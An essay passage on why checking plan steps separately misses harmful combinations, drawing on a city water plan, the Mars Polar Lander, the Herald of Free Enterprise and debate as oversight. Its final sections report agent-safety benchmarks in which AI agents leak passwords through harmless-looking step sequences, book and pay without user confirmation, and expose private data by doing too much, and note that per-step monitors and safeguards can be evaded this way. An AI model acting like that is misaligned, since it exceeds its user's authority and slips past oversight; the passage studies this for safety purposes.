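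Similarly, a rule might say that how people voted must not affect which districts can be cut off during a shortage. An outline that lets managers cut off any district satisfies this rule. A detailed schedule that always cuts off the districts that opposed the mayor stays within the outline but violates the rule. Adding detail can't break a rule about single runs in this way, but it can break some rules about sets of runs, so the council would have to check the plan against those again once someone has filled in the details.

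Computer scientists have since developed languages for writing such rules precisely. One of the best known is HyperLTL, which Finkbeiner describes in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025). But even a precise rule must be applied to a realistic set of runs. If the model puts plant B and the county on separate rivers, every decade it simulates will be wrong in the same way.

### When every part does its job

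NASA's Mars Polar Lander disappeared while descending to the planet in December 1999. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), the safety engineer Nancy Leveson uses it as an example of an accident in which no part failed. She explains that the lander's legs produced false signals as they unfolded, which engineers expected. But the people who wrote the software had been told that such signals meant the lander had touched down, so the software shut off the engines. The legs and the software both met their specifications, but the designers hadn't accounted for how the legs' signals would affect the software.

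The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission, calculated in its *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) that the engines would have stopped about 40 metres above the ground. The lander would then have hit the surface at about 22 metres per second instead of the planned 2.4.

JPL blames the software more than Leveson does. It says the software was supposed to ignore any signal from before that point in the descent, but the programmers hadn't implemented this properly. *The role of software in spacecraft accidents* (2017), a summary of research on such losses, helps to reconcile the two accounts by explaining that the false signals were known but the software requirements didn't mention them. The software therefore met its written requirements but didn't do what its designers intended, and whether it "failed" depends on which standard is applied. Someone who checked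 it only against the written requirements would have approved it.

The lander sent no data during its descent, so nobody can confirm that its engine shut down early. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* calls the evidence for an early shutdown compelling but says other causes can't be ruled out.

Before the landing, more than 50 senior experts examined what could go wrong, and their list included a false touchdown signal. They had found the dangerous combination, but instead of requiring the test they needed, they accepted the contractor's description of how it had designed and tested the software and stopped worrying about the problem.

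Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, thought such accidents were inevitable in some systems. These systems are interactively complex, meaning their parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned or can easily see. They are also tightly coupled, so a change in one part quickly affects others. Perrow concluded that people shouldn't build such a system if an accident would be catastrophic.

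In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) agree with Perrow that complex interactions and tight coupling increase risk, but they reject his conclusion that accidents in such systems are inevitable. They argue that he considered only one engineering remedy, adding backups. Backups do add complexity and can cause accidents. In 1966, a piece of metal that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature in a Michigan reactor broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But designers can also simplify a system or separate its parts. For example, air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart that they have time to correct a mistake.

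Hopkins is harsher in *The limits of normal accident theory*, where he argues that the theory covers very few accidents, defines its concepts badly and is wrong in some important respects. The vague definitions make Perrow's claim difficult to test. If a complex system runs for 30 years without a disaster, a supporter can say that the disaster is still to come or that the system wasn't tightly coupled.

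Perrow's two features are still useful for comparing versions of a plan. If the council closes A and ends the contract, the city is short by 20 units a day. Without storage, taps run dry immediately. A reservoir holding 600 units would cover the shortage for 30 days, long enough to notice the problem and perhaps buy water elsewhere. Dulac and colleagues point out that shipbuilders can provide lifeboats without predicting every way a ship might sink. Similarly, the reservoir gives the city time whether the shortage comes from two bad decisions, a low river or a factory nobody expected.

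### How many combinations there are

A plan with *n* steps has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and 2ⁿ subsets. For 20 steps, this means:

| What a specialist checks | Number | Time at one hour each |
|---|---|---|
| Single steps | 20 | Half a week |
| Pairs | 190 | Five weeks |
| Triples | 1,140 | Seven months |
| All subsets | 1,048,576 | About 500 years |

These figures ignore the order of the steps, which mattered in the block puzzle.

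Checking steps only in pairs isn't enough, because an accident can depend on more than two conditions. In 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. A sister ship had once made the same crossing with its doors open and arrived safely, so open doors did not always lead to a capsize. On the *Herald*, the crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep, and the officer who should have checked them had gone back to the wheelhouse early to keep to the schedule. The captain couldn't see the doors and had no indicator to show that they were open. The ship was in shallow water, and investigators thought that at a lower speed there might have been time to close the doors. The car deck had no dividers to stop water from running to one side.

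Leveson draws on an analysis by Jens Rasmussen, who studied how people and technology cause accidents together. Separate groups had decided on the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo and the timetable without knowing how their decisions affected each other, and each decision could look correct to the people making it.

With the right supply figures, a program could check in seconds whether any of the million subsets overdraws a shared resource. If every step only uses up water, it needs to check only the complete plan, because no smaller set of steps can use more. This shortcut fails if some steps add water. Suppose the plan also includes wells that supply 30 units. Closing A, ending the contract and drilling the wells leaves 110 units, which is enough, but if the drilling is late the city has only 80. A reviewer therefore has to consider which steps might be delayed or abandoned.

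Splitting the plan into separate groups also reduces the number of subsets to check. If 20 steps fall into five groups of four, and no group affects another, there are only 5 × 2⁴ = 80 subsets. But the shared river would mean the groups are not separate, and checking within each group would not reveal this.

### Leaving the search to a critic

In a debate, the judge doesn't have to search for harmful combinations of steps. The proposer claims that no combination will do harm, and the critic has to name only one that will. For example, the critic might say, "If you close plant A and end the contract, you will have 80 units," which the judge can check with two documents and a subtraction. The critic can identify any subset of a 20-step plan with 20 yes-or-no answers, one for each step. A 40-step plan has about a trillion subsets, but identifying one takes only 40 answers.

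Debate is a good way to reduce the judge's work of searching for harmful combinations when the critic has already found the combination and the judge can confirm the harm before the decision. The shared supply example meets both conditions. Debate might also have helped with the Mars lander, since a critic who had raised the false signal would have gained by demanding a test of the software instead of accepting a description of it.

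The reply fails if nobody has found the combination. A critic who simulated one subset of steps per second would need about 12 days to check every subset of a 20-step plan, and about 35,000 years for a 40-step plan. In practice the critic would follow clues, such as two steps that mention the same pipe, but a clash with a hidden cause may leave no clues. If the critic suspects a clash but can't say which steps cause it, the judge faces the same difficulty as with an obfuscated argument.

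If a critic finds no harmful combinations of steps, that is some evidence that the plan is safe, but how much depends on how good the critic is at finding them. The council could test this by secretly adding harmful combinations to copies of the plan. If the critic found only eight out of 20, finding none in the real plan would be little evidence that it is safe. Finding 19 would be encouraging, but the test could include only combinations that somebody had already thought of.

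The reply also fails when the harm depends on a forecast. A critic can show that plant B and the county use the same river and that a 40% fall would cut the supply to 78 units. The judge can confirm both claims, but not whether the river will fall that far in the next ten years. The critique is still useful because it turns an unnoticed interaction risk into an explicit residual forecast, so the council knows to protect itself against a low river. For instance, if the council mothballed plant A, it could restart the plant after such a fall and have 148 units.

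The bottling factory is harder still, because the critic would have to predict how the company would respond to a price the city has not yet announced, and the company itself might not know.

### AI agents whose actions add up to harm

AI agents can complete a sequence of actions in minutes, so researchers can observe the kind of harm that someone overseeing a long-horizon plan has to anticipate. *SafetyDrift* (2026) examines sequences in which each action appears safe but the whole breaks a safety rule. For example, an agent reads an internal document containing passwords, then sends an email that leaks them. Most of the sequences it studies have two to 25 steps.

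*SafetyDrift* argues that a monitor judging each step separately can't detect when an agent leaks passwords by reading a document and then sending an email. That is true if the monitor has no memory, but one that recorded which documents the agent had read could block the email. This rule is close to Clarkson and Schneider's rule about files and networks, which a checker can apply to a single run. Password leaks are therefore among the easier interaction risks to catch, if someone has already thought of the rule.

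An overseer also has to catch the problem in time. *PASTABench* (2026) contains 1,139 sequences marked with the first visible sign of danger and the turn at which continuing would cause irreversible harm. A monitor is useful only if it raises the alarm between those two points. In the water plan, this period might run from a rise in demand to the demolition of plant A.

*CAPSafe* (2026) tests agents meant to act in physical surroundings, such as homes, on two tasks. In one, the agent judges whether a single action is safe in its setting, and in the other it writes a plan that must be both safe and successful. Agents that recognised hazards well in single actions didn't necessarily write safe plans. This is a reason not to treat an AI's good judgment of leaf claims as evidence that it can judge the whole plan.

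*LPS-Bench* (2026) tests agents that carry out long tasks on a computer. In one case, a user asks the agent to log in to a booking site and reserve a whole row of seats so a group can sit together. Claude Sonnet 4.5 guessed which group the user meant, added the seats to the basket and paid with a method the user hadn't confirmed. A safer agent also looked up information first, but it stopped before booking to ask about the group, the date and the payment. The danger came from committing to a booking while several small questions were still open, rather than from looking things up.

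More capable agents aren't always safer. In *LiveClawBench* (2026), Kimi-K2.7-Code was the best at completing tasks but scored 51.3 for safety, while GLM-5.1 scored 59.5. Capable agents often did harm by doing too much, such as combining information from several services and exposing something private. They were also better at refusing requests that looked suspicious than at noticing risks in ordinary work. People can use similar weaknesses to evade safeguards, because checking each request separately may miss what the requests achieve together.

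In all these tests, the researchers knew what harm to look for and could see it soon after the agent acted. The tests provide little evidence about a cause that nobody has noticed or about how a city's residents will respond over several years.

### Ways to check the whole plan

The council has four main ways to look for interactions that a check of separate steps would miss:

| Method | Shared supply | Shared river | Bottling factory |
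|---|---|---|---|
| Check each step against the changes already made | Catches it | Catches it only if the record mentions the river | Catches it only once someone has recorded the extra demand |
| Have one reviewer read the whole plan | Should catch it | May catch it by asking where the water comes from | May foresee it |
| Simulate the plan | Catches it | Catches it if the model includes the shared river | Catches it if the model includes how firms respond to prices |
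| Carry out the plan in stages | Catches it if someone updates the figures at each stage | Catches it only if the river falls during a stage | Catches it if the company responds before the next stage |

Checking each step against the accumulated state requires the least work, with 20 checks for a 20-step plan. After plant A closes, the record shows 130 units, so ending a contract for 50 fails the check. It would have passed if the reviewer had used the original 200 units.

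The method favours whichever step comes first, though. The council might have preferred to keep plant A and end the contract, but it may have demolished the plant by the time it considers the contract. So it should work through the whole sequence on paper before taking any step that it can't reverse. The council also needs a complete record. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* notes that a monitor reading every agent's context would help, but that agents may belong to different parties. The county, for instance, may not tell the city how much water it has promised to other towns.

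A reviewer who reads the whole plan can ask questions that no record would prompt, such as where the county gets its water. AI systems can now read plans that are too long for a councillor to read, but an AI reviewer that shares the planner's training may miss the same problems. Human reviewers need enough time. JPL found that many of the Mars lander's developers worked 60 hours a week and that many key technical areas had only one person each. It concluded that the team had too little time to think about the unintended consequences of its daily decisions.

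Simulation can reveal combinations that nobody thought of, as long as they follow from relationships in the model. But a model's simplifications can also interact. JPL judged that no single simplification in its models of the lander's descent was worrying, but that together they might have reduced the lander's control margin to an unacceptable level. It also found that the project had relied on some models that nobody had thoroughly validated. Similarly, a river model that slightly overstates rainfall and understates evaporation could make a dangerous plan look safe, although each error would be harmless by itself.

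Staged execution is the only one of the four that can reveal how people actually respond. The city could cut water charges first and see whether demand rises before it closes plant A, but it must be willing to stop if it does. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) reports that AI agents become safer if they can quit partway through a task. Quitting does little harm when an agent is sending emails, but a city that stops halfway through replacing its mains may be worse off than if it had never started.

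Stages are also a poor way to learn about rare events. A one-year stage will probably pass without a severe drought, even if the plan would cope badly with one. The council would need to ask about the river directly and simulate a drought.

The order of the stages also matters. The council could cut charges, watch demand for two summers, and then run the city without plant A for a month while the plant can still be restarted. It could sell the site last, because the sale could not be reversed.
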